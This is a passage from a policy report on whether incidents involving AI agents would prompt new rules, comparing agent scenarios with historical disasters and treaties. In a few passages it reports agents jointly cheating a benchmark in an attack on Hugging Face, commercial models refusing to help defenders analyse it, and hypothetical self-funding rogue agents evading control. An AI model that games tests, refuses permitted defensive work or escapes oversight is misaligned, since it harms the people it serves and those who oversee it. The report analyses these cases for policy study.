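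The paper concludes that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response. By its definition, an adequate response must prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than all humans. A law requiring companies to report incidents would fall far short of that, but it would still be a new rule. The paper leaves fully autonomous rogue AI for later research.

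### Grading the attack and the five scenarios

The table applies the eight conditions to the attack on Hugging Face and to the five invented scenarios. The grades are this report's judgement. An event meets the standard here if it leads to binding new rules for AI agents, which is a lower standard than the essay's. The first row grades whether each scenario could plausibly happen in the next few years, and the other rows assume that it has happened.

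| Condition | Hugging Face attack | Shared provider wiped | Same mistake in many firms | Hospital attack | Personal agents | Agents that pay their own way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Pass | Pass | Pass | Uncertain | Pass | Fail |
| Timely | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Visceral | Fail | Uncertain | Fail | Pass | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Sudden | Uncertain | Pass | Uncertain | Pass | Fail | Fail |
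| Unexpected | Uncertain | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Uncertain |
| Attributed to AI | Pass | Pass | Pass | Uncertain | Fail | Uncertain |
| Backlash | Uncertain | Fail | Uncertain | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Ready response | Uncertain | Pass | Pass | Uncertain | Pass | Fail |

The July attack on Hugging Face meets the "likely" condition because it happened. It also supports the view that AI systems would fail in alarming ways without trying to take over anything, since the agents were mostly trying to pass a test and made little effort to hide from people. That view was a reply to some people who worry about AI takeover, who used to argue that warning shots would be very rare because an AI would either be too weak to frighten anyone or clever enough to wait until it could win.

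The attack lacked visceral impact. Nobody lost a job or missed an operation, and there was nothing to film. The most striking evidence is the agents' messages to one another, most of which make sense only to readers who know what a benchmark scorer is. The attack took a weekend, but the news came out over six weeks. As for surprise, researchers had long known that agents cheat on tests, but few people outside the field expected hundreds of them to do it together.

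Backlash was the hardest factor to grade. The attack is a good argument for restraining agents, but Hugging Face's staff also found that commercial AI models refused to help them analyse it. A company could use those refusals to argue for stronger models with fewer restrictions, at least for defenders. Alarm can easily speed up a technology's development. For example, when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, frightened Americans demanded more rockets and more science.

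The hospital attack has the best grades and comes closest to Birkland's definition, but attribution could be hard. Many of the patients would already be seriously ill, so doctors might not be able to prove that a delay caused a particular death. Investigators would also have to establish that the intruder was an AI agent, and then whose it was. The research company might not know the agent was its own, since it had asked only for waiting times. In July, Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose they were.

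The deletion at the shared payroll provider meets as many of the conditions as the hospital attack, but it would probably do less to change the rules for AI. The obvious lesson would be to keep backups under a separate key. Customers would blame the provider, and a legislature might pass a law about data storage that hardly mentioned AI. Counting the conditions an accident meets is therefore misleading, because a ready response does little to change AI rules if people want to use it on a different problem.

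If thousands of firms made the same mistaken payments, the cause would be easier to trace because the errors would all start on the night the developer changed the model. But the news coverage would be about credit notes, and few voters would stay angry once honest suppliers had returned the money.

A backlash against agents that fund themselves would meet little resistance, because no customer would miss them and no company would defend them. But they would spread gradually, and could look like ordinary criminal software until someone discovered that no criminal was controlling them. Governments would also have no obvious rule to apply once copies were running in several countries. A law requiring cloud companies to identify their customers would be more useful before the agents got loose than after.

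### Why large totals can go unnoticed

Harm from personal agents is unlikely to trigger new rules, even though it could affect a great many people. The clearest case is the earlier example of overpaid household bills, which cost $1.2 billion a year in total, spread across many households. If one town of 20,000 people lost the same amount, that would be $60,000 per person. The loss would be on the news that night, and the town's representatives would have to respond.

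When the loss is spread over 20 million households, it meets almost none of the conditions for getting public attention. Few people get upset about $5 a month. No single event reveals the loss, and people already expect mistakes on their bills. If they noticed at all, most would blame the electricity company. Without a culprit there is not much backlash, even though a suitable rule, such as requiring agents to ask before paying an unusual amount, would be easy to write.

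It also wouldn't meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because the losses are neither sudden nor concentrated on a place or a recognisable group, and the victims have only the software in common. A few severe injuries caused by personal agents would be slightly more likely to trigger new rules. One family whose relative was left without medicine could make the danger vivid to everyone else, but only if somebody traced the missing prescription to the agent.

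Diffuse harm can also reach the agenda through official figures. Kingdon noted that changes in figures such as the unemployment rate can open a policy window. DeLeo and colleagues add that when such figures rise very fast, as Ebola cases did in 2014, the effect is much like that of a sudden disaster. A regulator that compared agents' payments with the original bills could find the missing $1.2 billion and publish it as a single figure. But somebody has to collect the data first, and the existing incident databases depend on people reporting losses they have noticed.

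### How far to trust such lists

These lists fit past cases too easily, which is their main weakness. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 led to a major law, and it is easy to explain that afterward by pointing to the pictures of oil-covered wildlife in the Alaskan wilderness. If Congress had not passed the law, the same person could have said that Alaska was too remote for most voters to care. Birkland admits that his theory is "entirely retrodictive", meaning it explains events only after their effects are known.

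Eight conditions, each with three possible grades, allow 6,561 patterns, far more than the number of disasters anyone has studied in detail. The list doesn't weight the conditions, so we can't use it to tell whether strong attribution makes up for a lack of surprise. Some conditions also overlap, because people are unlikely to turn against AI for something they don't think it did. The best-known cases are often well known because they changed the law, so a fair test would need to include all the similar accidents that people have forgotten.

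Researchers have rarely tested whether such lists of conditions predict new rules. They could ask people to grade new incidents against a list within a week, before any government had responded, and then compare the grades with the laws that followed. They could also have people grade old accidents from descriptions that leave out the names and outcomes. If accidents with high grades led to new rules no more often than the others, the list would be useless for forecasting.

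The grades for the July attack aren't purely a prediction either, because governments had already had almost five months to respond by December 2026. Taken at face value, they suggest that the attack will lead to a lot of debate but few binding rules unless a more visceral event follows. In his early work, Birkland looked for an event's effects in the two years after it, so July 2028 would be a reasonable date to check what the attack changed.

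## How past technology failures changed national rules

The United States has had to decide how to handle dangerous new machines since its first steamboats. Its responses to six technology failures, from bursting boilers to a faulty software update, ranged from creating a federal agency to holding a single committee hearing.

### Steamboat boilers: a weak law, then a strong one

Boiler explosions began killing people on American steamboats in 1816. The next year Philadelphia's city council asked a panel of experts for advice, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. The panel recommended testing boilers the way gunmakers tested barrels and fitting each boiler with two safety valves, one of them locked so that the crew couldn't tamper with it. The state legislature ignored the proposals.

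Congress failed to pass bills on steamboat boiler safety in 1824 and 1832. Between those two attempts, a steamboat explosion near Memphis killed about 60 people, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. The institute blew up test boilers in a quarry and in 1836 recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties. The Senate passed a bill in January 1838, but the House refused to pass it.

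On 25 April 1838 the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati. *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard* (Voulgaris) puts the deaths at 136, while *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) gives 151. Two other steamboat explosions that spring each killed more than 100 people. The House dropped its opposition to a steamboat safety bill, which became law on 7 July, 73 days after the Moselle disaster.

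Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required a boiler inspection every six months but set no standard for passing one. The owner paid the inspector $5 each time. Inspectors earned nothing else from the job, so a strict one risked losing customers. The Act also made fatal negligence manslaughter, and it treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. But few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them.

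Explosions continued, and in 1852 Congress passed a much stronger law. The government now paid the inspectors, who tested each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots. The law required a locked safety valve, 35 years after the Philadelphia panel asked for one.

Early reports on whether the steamboat law worked conflicted. A supporter wrote to Scientific American that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in the law's first seven months (*The New Steamboat Law*), but the magazine's *Steamboat Accidents* said that a great number of accidents had happened since the law took effect. Figures compiled by Langlois and colleagues mostly support the letter. They imply that explosions on the western rivers killed about 240 people in 1852 and about 10 in 1853.

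But steamboats had been getting safer for decades, thanks to better pumps and gauges. Langlois and colleagues projected that trend and found that explosions per person-mile were 77% below the projection in 1853 and still 42% below in 1860. They found no measurable effect from the 1838 Act.

Legislatures tend to act after terrible years, so their laws often get credit for a return to normal. Even the 1838 law would have looked successful in a simple before-and-after comparison, because the average yearly death rate was about two-thirds lower in the five years after 1838 than in the five years ending in 1838. But 1838 was an exceptionally bad year, so the death rate would probably have fallen anyway.

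### Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

In autumn 1937 a Tennessee company sold an "elixir" of sulfanilamide, a new drug for infections, dissolved in the poison diethylene glycol. The company's pharmacist had checked its appearance, flavour and fragrance, but not its safety. The product killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recovered nearly all of the 240 gallons, but its only legal ground for seizing them was that an "elixir" had to contain alcohol and this one didn't.

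A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been before Congress since June 1933. David Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft it, tells its story in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Most newspapers ignored the bill, which threatened their advertising revenue. The New York Times put it on the front page only once in five years, and that was because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Cavers thought there was seldom much doubt that some law would pass. The fight was over how much it would require. By 1937 the bill had stalled, according to FDA's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*.

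None of these drafts included the most important clause, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Senator Royal Copeland proposed it after the deaths. Cavers admits that the disaster could have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier drafts. The clause became law in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. The reformers still did not get everything they wanted, because in March 1938 Congress had given control of drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, which they considered too gentle with advertisers.

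The 1938 Act helped keep thalidomide off general sale in the United States. The sedative caused thousands of severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. When an American company applied to sell it, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, used the Act's safety clause to keep demanding better evidence.

The near miss helped a different law pass. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices. By June 1962, opponents had greatly weakened his bill. In July, the Washington Post published Kelsey's story. Congress revived the bill, and President Kennedy signed it in October.

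Oncozine's *A Therapeutic Disaster Results in Better Regulation* explains that the 1962 law required companies to prove that a new drug worked. *Dying for Regulatory Reform*, a Competitive Enterprise Institute opinion piece critical of the FDA, adds that under the 1938 Act a company could sell a drug unless the agency refused approval, but after 1962 it had to wait for approval. Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The law's tighter rules for drug trials fitted the problem better, because the company had supplied thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors through such trials.

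The FDA later found that about 1,000 of some 3,400 older products did not work as claimed. But the economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and researchers still argue about how many useful medicines it delayed.

### The Grand Canyon collision

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both were in uncontrolled airspace, where pilots alone were responsible for avoiding other aircraft, according to CBS News.

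The government already knew that its air traffic system was out of date. In February, four months before the collision, President Eisenhower had appointed an adviser, Edward Curtis, to plan a new one. Curtis's report of May 1957 proposed an independent aviation agency by 1959, according to *Air Law*, a note in the Michigan Law Review. Congress passed a preliminary law that summer. The government also spent nearly $250 million on modernising air traffic control, HistoryNet reports.

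Congress created the agency itself only after more accidents. In April and May 1958, military jets hit two airliners, killing 61 people in all. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill the day after the second collision. Eisenhower called for swift passage in June, as FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* describes, and signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August, three months after the second collision and 26 months after the one over the Grand Canyon.

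The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 put civil and military flights under one air traffic authority. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* calls the 1956 Grand Canyon collision a major factor in the agency's creation. That is fair, though the agency would probably have been created in some form without the collision.

Collisions continued under the new agency. Two airliners hit each other over New York in December 1960, killing 134 people, including some on the ground. Such accidents later became very rare as radar and cockpit warning systems improved. But in January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67. Investigators found that aircraft had come dangerously close to each other there 85 times in a little over three years. The agency had the data to spot the danger but had not acted on it.

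### Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left their homes. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of cooling water. About half of the reactor core melted. The clean-up took 14 years and cost about $1 billion.

Almost the same thing had happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The valve stuck and the operators cut the water, but the reactor was running at only 9% power and they realised their mistake in time. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to send new instructions to other plants, but it had still not done so when the Pennsylvania operators made the same mistake.

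President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Its report, published that October, blamed poor training and complacency more than faulty equipment. The commission also recommended replacing the five members who ran the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with a single administrator, but Carter kept the five and gave their chairman more power. The NRC required better training and clearer control rooms. In August 1980 it also required an emergency plan for the area within about ten miles of each plant.

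The electricity companies moved faster, founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO sends experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant and gives the plant a confidential grade. Competitors rarely agree to such inspections, but these companies had an unusually strong reason to, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. Their shared insurer also required membership.

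The combination seems to have worked fairly well. A typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times per year of operation in 1980, and less than once by the late 1990s. It is hard to separate INPO's share of that improvement from the NRC's. But neither body noticed that acid was eating through the lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse until workers found a large hole in 2002. The reforms also made reactors more expensive. The NRC approved no new ones until 2012, although rising costs had already led companies to cancel orders before the accident.

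### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Some shares sold for a cent, and exchanges later cancelled about 20,000 trades. Regulators concluded that a fund's automated sale of futures worth $4.1 billion had set off the fall and that high-speed trading programs had made it worse. Some researchers disagreed. In 2015, prosecutors charged a trader working from a house in London with contributing to the crash.

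The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) acted before it knew the cause. On 10 June, 35 days after the crash, it approved a circuit breaker that paused trading for five minutes in any large company's shares if their price moved by 10% within five minutes. In November it adopted a rule, proposed in January before the crash, that required brokers to have automatic checks to block mistaken orders.

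The second rule was in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of the firm's eight servers, and old code on that server ran and sent millions of orders. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Regulators had foreseen this kind of accident and required firms to guard against it, but Knight's checks were inadequate. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, the first penalty under the rule.

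In November 2014 the SEC adopted a rule requiring exchanges and other major trading platforms to test their systems, keep backups and report failures. It replaced a voluntary scheme that dated from around 1990. Knight's loss had strengthened the case for the rule, but the rule did not cover ordinary brokers like Knight.

The circuit breakers had a mixed record. On one chaotic morning in August 2015, their successors halted trading nearly 1,300 times, and some of the halts made it harder for traders to value funds.

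### CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. That is more than eleven times what Knight lost, and over the $1 billion threshold for large-scale harm.

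A CrowdStrike executive apologised at a House subcommittee hearing in September, but Congress passed no law in response. The European Union began applying new rules on banks' technology suppliers in January 2025, but it had adopted them in 2022.

The cause was clear, because CrowdStrike admitted it within hours. But Congress had no well-developed bill on software updates, and no federal agency supervised security software as the SEC supervises brokers. Most of the direct victims were companies with lawyers, and Delta, the airline that lost the most, sued. CrowdStrike also removed much of the pressure for a law by starting to release such updates in stages. A shared fault in AI agents could easily have the same outcome, because the developer would fix it within days and the customers would argue over who should pay for the losses.

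### What the cases share

Four conditions recur in these cases: rules had already been drafted, the public could picture the victims, the cause was clear, and an agency was able to act. The table lists the two drug cases separately and combines the two trading failures.

| Case | Draft ready | Identifiable victims | Clear cause | Agency able to act | Time to new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moselle, 1838 | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No | 73 days |
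| Elixir, 1937 | Yes, but without the key clause | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 8 months |
| Thalidomide, 1962 | Yes, but for other problems | Yes, mostly abroad | Yes | Yes | About 3 months from the press story |
| Grand Canyon, 1956 | In preparation | Yes | Yes | Divided | 26 months to the main Act |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No | No deaths | Yes | Yes | 9 months (INPO), 17 months (emergency plans) |
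| Flash Crash and Knight | Partly | Few | Disputed, then clear | Yes | 35 days after the crash |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | No | Mostly companies | Yes | No | No law |

Each of the four conditions was missing in at least one case where new rules followed. Congress passed a steamboat safety law in 1838 while its members were still arguing about whether machines or careless crews caused explosions. The Three Mile Island accident led to new rules even though it killed no one.

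Having an agency already in place seems to matter most for speed. The SEC could change trading rules in five weeks because it already had the legal power, while the Grand Canyon reforms needed Congress to create a new authority. Agencies also draft many of the bills. FDA officials supplied most of the ideas for the 1933 drug bill. To show why the old law was failing, they displayed photographs and labels of harmful products in an exhibit that a columnist named the "Chamber of Horrors".

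A bill drafted before a disaster affects what the new rules say as well as whether they pass. Kefauver's bill was about prices and effectiveness, so Congress had largely those measures available when the public became frightened about safety. The main exception is the Elixir clause, which was written in response to the Elixir disaster and was the part of the Act that later kept thalidomide off the US market.

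### Disasters without laws, and laws without disasters

Six famous cases can't show how often disasters lead to rules. Carpenter and Sin (2007) write in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* that it is a "commonplace assertion" among scholars that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. But they found that hardly anyone had tested it, as Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) point out in *Recalibrating risk*.

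*Recalibrating risk* is the last chapter of *Policy Shock*, a volume on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Its editors chose cases in which rules had changed, to study how governments respond rather than whether they do. They name as exceptions Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy, which perhaps produced no significant change in regulation, and the 1990 programme to reduce acid rain, which did not follow a crisis.

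Studying only the cases where a law followed an accident can mislead. Suppose a country has 200 serious accidents, scattered at random over a century, and passes 20 safety laws, each within two years after an accident. That timing is weak evidence that accidents cause laws, because at an average of two accidents a year, about 98% of all dates fall within two years after one. Laws passed on random days would show nearly the same pattern. Even if each law did respond to a different accident, the other 180 accidents led to no law.

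Steamboat boilers exploded on the western rivers in every year from 1825 to 1860, so any steamboat law was bound to follow an explosion. Comparing death tolls across all the years is a better test of whether deaths led to laws. Figures from Langlois and colleagues imply that the three deadliest years were 1838, 1850 and 1852, with roughly 280, 260 and 240 deaths. Congress passed its two main steamboat laws in 1838 and 1852, which suggests that deaths did matter, but it passed no comparable law in 1850, when more people died than in 1852. The death rate per mile was highest in 1830, when Congress settled for an investigation.

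The Elixir deaths probably led to the 1938 drug law's requirement to show that new drugs were safe. Nobody had put that requirement in the bill before the deaths, so it probably would not have passed then without them. The law's rules on cosmetics and false labels had been in draft for five years and would probably have passed in some form anyway.

A disaster can also prompt a bill that takes years to pass. When the excursion ship Eastland rolled over in Chicago in 1915, 812 people died. Members of Congress introduced legislation as a direct result, but Voulgaris reports that it took nearly 20 more years to pass, so a review two years after the disaster would have missed it.

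### Are rules made in haste badly aimed?

Some scholars think a public shock is a poor guide to which dangers need rules. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from the finding that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. When a frightening story spreads, each person who repeats it makes the danger seem more plausible to the next. Some people believe it because they have no other information, while others keep their doubts to themselves because they don't want to seem heartless. Kuran and Sunstein call the result an "availability cascade", and they use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for the activists, companies or officials who try to start one.

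Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a canal where a company had buried 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978 residents learned that chemicals were getting into basements. Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, organised them so effectively that the story stayed in the national news for two years. Early studies reported miscarriages and damaged chromosomes. Scientists later discredited those studies, but by then the government had agreed to move more than 900 families.

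In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up abandoned waste sites, with $1.6 billion for the first five years. By 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. Follow-up studies found no abnormal pattern of illness among residents of Love Canal, the waste site that helped prompt the law. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the money could have saved more lives elsewhere.

A hurried rule can add to the danger it addresses. The historian George Hilton argued that the Eastland, an already unstable ship, capsized partly because its owners had added lifeboats and rafts in line with reforms that followed the sinking of the Titanic. The extra weight made the ship top-heavy.

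The critics are right that public alarm often leads to the wrong priorities, but Love Canal, their leading example, is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency were drafting a law on waste sites before Love Canal became news. The economists Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti later compared births close to Superfund sites with births slightly farther away, and found that clean-ups reduced birth defects by roughly 20 to 25%. So even if the scare exaggerated the danger at Love Canal, it may have produced a law that protected children elsewhere. Kuran and Sunstein themselves accept that such campaigns often do good by forcing governments to face neglected problems.

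Rules can also miss their target when they aren't rushed. The 1838 steamboat law was weak even though reformers had been asking for inspections for two decades. The drug reformers had five years to prepare and still lost control of advertising. In both cases opponents had time to weaken the bill, and the shock came too late or was too small to undo all of their work.

Kuran and Sunstein would better protect officials from sudden public demands and require expert review and cost-benefit analysis. *Policy Shock* argues for permanent teams of expert investigators, who could establish what went wrong before legislators choose a remedy. That would help most when the first explanation is wrong, as several theories about boiler explosions were. But investigation takes time, and explosions on the western rivers killed about 450 people between 1831 and 1837, while the Franklin Institute ran its experiments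 and Congress argued. A strong inspection law might have saved many of them, even if some of the science behind it was wrong.

A regulator can sometimes act quickly and correct its mistakes later. In June 2010 the SEC introduced circuit breakers, which pause trading, as a six-month trial covering only the companies in the S&P 500. It extended them to more shares that September. A single mistaken trade could set off a pause, so from 2013 the SEC replaced them with a system that blocks trades too far from the recent price.

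## Why some disasters produced treaties and others did not

The SEC could try out a trading rule for six months and then replace it because American exchanges had to obey. No authority can impose rules on governments in the same way. A treaty binds only the countries that join it, and a few reluctant countries can get its important provisions removed. Rogue agents are partly an international problem because they work over the internet. For example, an American company's agents filled a German wiki with junk.

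### Chernobyl and Fukushima

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government kept quiet for almost three days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected abnormal radiation and Sweden demanded an explanation. By then fallout was spreading across Europe.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-affiliated body to which both sides in the Cold War belonged, called in government experts. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* reports that experts from 62 countries drafted two treaties in five weeks. The agency's members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and 50 countries signed at once, including the United States and the Soviet Union. The drafters had a head start because the agency had already published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and on emergency aid.

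The first treaty requires a country to report the time, place and nature of a nuclear accident to the agency and to any country it may affect. It took effect in October 1986 and now has 136 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. The second sets out how a country can ask for help and who pays for it.

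Neither treaty made reactors safer. Countries must report an accident only if radiation may cross a border and could matter for another country's safety. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reports that the Netherlands wanted countries to report any accident that led to emergency measures outside the plant, but the conference postponed the idea. The Soviet Union refused to compensate West European countries, which said they had lost hundreds of millions of dollars, mainly in contaminated food. Hans Blix, who ran the International Atomic Energy Agency, called the reporting treaty "the common denominator that was achievable today".

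The treaty might not even have brought an earlier warning about Chernobyl. The head of the Soviet delegation said that officials had not grasped the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would leave the country. That was a convenient excuse, but if it was true, the officials would not have known that other countries needed a warning.

The March 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan, was rated level 7, the highest on the international severity scale and the same as Chernobyl. That September, the IAEA's members endorsed a non-binding Action Plan covering 12 areas of nuclear safety. It encouraged countries to open their plants to outside checks, but these would take place only if a country asked for them. Canada complained that people would see the plan as "a timid response", according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency’s Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011).

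In December 2013 Switzerland proposed strengthening the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty prompted by the Chernobyl disaster, with an amendment requiring old reactors as well as new ones to meet specific safety targets. *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015) explains that countries with older reactors, including the United States, expected to have to close some of them because modern equipment would cost too much or wouldn't fit. In February 2015 the treaty's members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

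Accounts differ on Russia's position. Hibbs says that right after the accident Russia joined Switzerland in proposing compulsory inspections. An unnamed diplomat quoted by Claims Journal that September listed Russia among the main opponents of a stronger agency. Russia may have changed its position in between.

Most of Fukushima's fallout landed in Japan or the Pacific, so other countries had less reason to feel like victims than they did after Chernobyl. But the two sets of negotiators were also asking for different things. After Chernobyl they asked governments to warn their neighbours of accidents, which requires little of a government. After Fukushima they asked for binding safety standards, which could force a government to close several power stations. Governments had not accepted such standards after Chernobyl either. Blix said in 1986 that the agency would consider mandatory minimum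 standards, yet the 1994 convention contained no specific technical requirements. By 2011 the easy reforms were already in place, and the remaining ones were still hard for governments to accept.

### The ozone hole

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are stable, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and many other products. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to joint research but not to cuts in CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over part of Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. On 16 September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which set binding cuts in CFCs.

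Although the Montreal Protocol followed the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, its chief American negotiator calls it preventive action rather than a response to harm. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, told the US Senate that most scientists had regarded the hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. Scientists established that CFCs were to blame only in March 1988, six months after the signing.

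The ozone hole probably still helped, because politicians could picture it more easily than a computer model. But the American public was not especially worried. In a poll that winter, ozone ranked fourteenth out of 28 environmental problems, according to Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*.

The prospect of a substitute mattered more. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had identified a replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. A treaty would create a market for the replacement, and DuPont eventually supported one. European manufacturers preferred to keep selling CFCs. Benedick's team came across an official European Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. But the substitute doesn't fully explain the treaty, because companies had little reason to develop a new chemical unless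 they expected governments to restrict the old one.

The first version of the protocol was modest. It covered eight chemicals, required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and set up expert panels to review the evidence regularly. As evidence of damage to the ozone layer grew, governments extended the list to more than 90 chemicals and agreed to phase them out. A fund paid for poorer countries to switch to substitutes. The protocol and the Vienna Convention became the first environmental treaties that every country had ratified, according to UNEP's *Ozone Timeline*.

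### COVID-19

COVID-19 killed millions of people and reached almost every country, but the treaty it prompted still has no legal force. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed in December 2021 to negotiate the treaty. They adopted it, as the Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025, more than five years after the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic.

Countries can't sign the agreement until they settle an annex on sharing pathogens (WHO, *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly*, 2026). Under the annex, a country that finds a dangerous new virus would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return would get access to the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them. Many poorer countries fear that they will hand over the virus and then be among the last to get the vaccine. An African proposal would keep samples and data with the country or region that found them and require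 manufacturers to sign contracts for access (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026).

In November 2026, negotiators were aiming to finish an annex to the Pandemic Agreement by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The United States has said it won't take part, UN Geneva (2025) reports.

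The pandemic changed binding law sooner through amendments to the International Health Regulations, an existing set of rules on reporting and handling outbreaks. WHO members adopted the amendments in June 2024, and they took effect in September 2025. They bind every member that doesn't reject them in time, whereas an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety needs three-quarters of the members to ratify it, so a government that does nothing helps to block it. Procedural differences like this one can decide whether a disaster leads to new law.

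### Five conditions

One comparison of these cases suggests that a shock is most likely to lead to an international agreement when an existing institution can bring governments together and draft a text, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main countries' political interests align, and a workable solution is already available.

| Condition | Chernobyl | Fukushima | Ozone hole | COVID-19 |
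|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the UN Environment Programme | Yes, the WHO |
| Clear attribution | Yes | Yes | Not until after the signing | Origin disputed |
| Harm across borders | Yes | Little | Expected | Yes |
| Aligned interests | Yes, on early warning | No | Not at first | No |
| Available solution | Yes, existing guidelines | Yes, but costly | Yes, substitutes on the way | Partly |
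| Result | Two binding treaties in 5 months | Voluntary plan in 6 months | Binding treaty in 28 months | Agreement in just over 5 years, not yet open for signature |

All four cases had an institution, so having one can't explain why the results differed. It may explain why treaties came so quickly after Chernobyl, since the Soviet Union might well have stayed away from a conference called by Western governments. But governments have also agreed treaties without an existing institution. When the Titanic sank in 1912, there was no permanent body for safety at sea. Britain called a conference, and 13 countries agreed a safety convention in less than two years, though the First World War kept it from taking effect. Campaigners and supportive governments also got a treaty banning landmines in 14 months, from 1996 to 1997, by working outside the usual UN forum, though the United States, Russia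 and China never joined it.

Clear attribution isn't essential either, as the Montreal Protocol shows. Aligned interests fit the results best, but partly because people judge alignment by who signed. In late 1986, interests in the ozone talks would have looked unaligned because the European Community opposed cuts. An agreement's cost to the countries whose consent it needs is a more useful test, because it can be estimated before talks begin. Early warning was cheap. Replacing CFCs was affordable, and some companies stood to gain. Sharing vaccines and rebuilding old reactors were costly for countries that could refuse.

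The conditions also overlap. DuPont's substitute, for example, was both an available solution and a change in American interests. Four famous cases are too few to test five conditions, for the same reasons the checklist for warning shots was hard to test.

Governments have signed some treaties without a disaster to prompt them. In 1959 twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit. Incidents in both places had alarmed governments. Argentine troops fired over the heads of a British party in Antarctica in 1952, and an American nuclear test in space damaged several satellites in 1962. But there had been no catastrophe in either place, and countries had little to lose by signing, since none had a profitable mine in Antarctica or a base on the Moon. AI companies and their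 governments, by contrast, already have a great deal to lose from a treaty that limits AI agents, and they invest more every year.

### How AI agents measure up in late 2026

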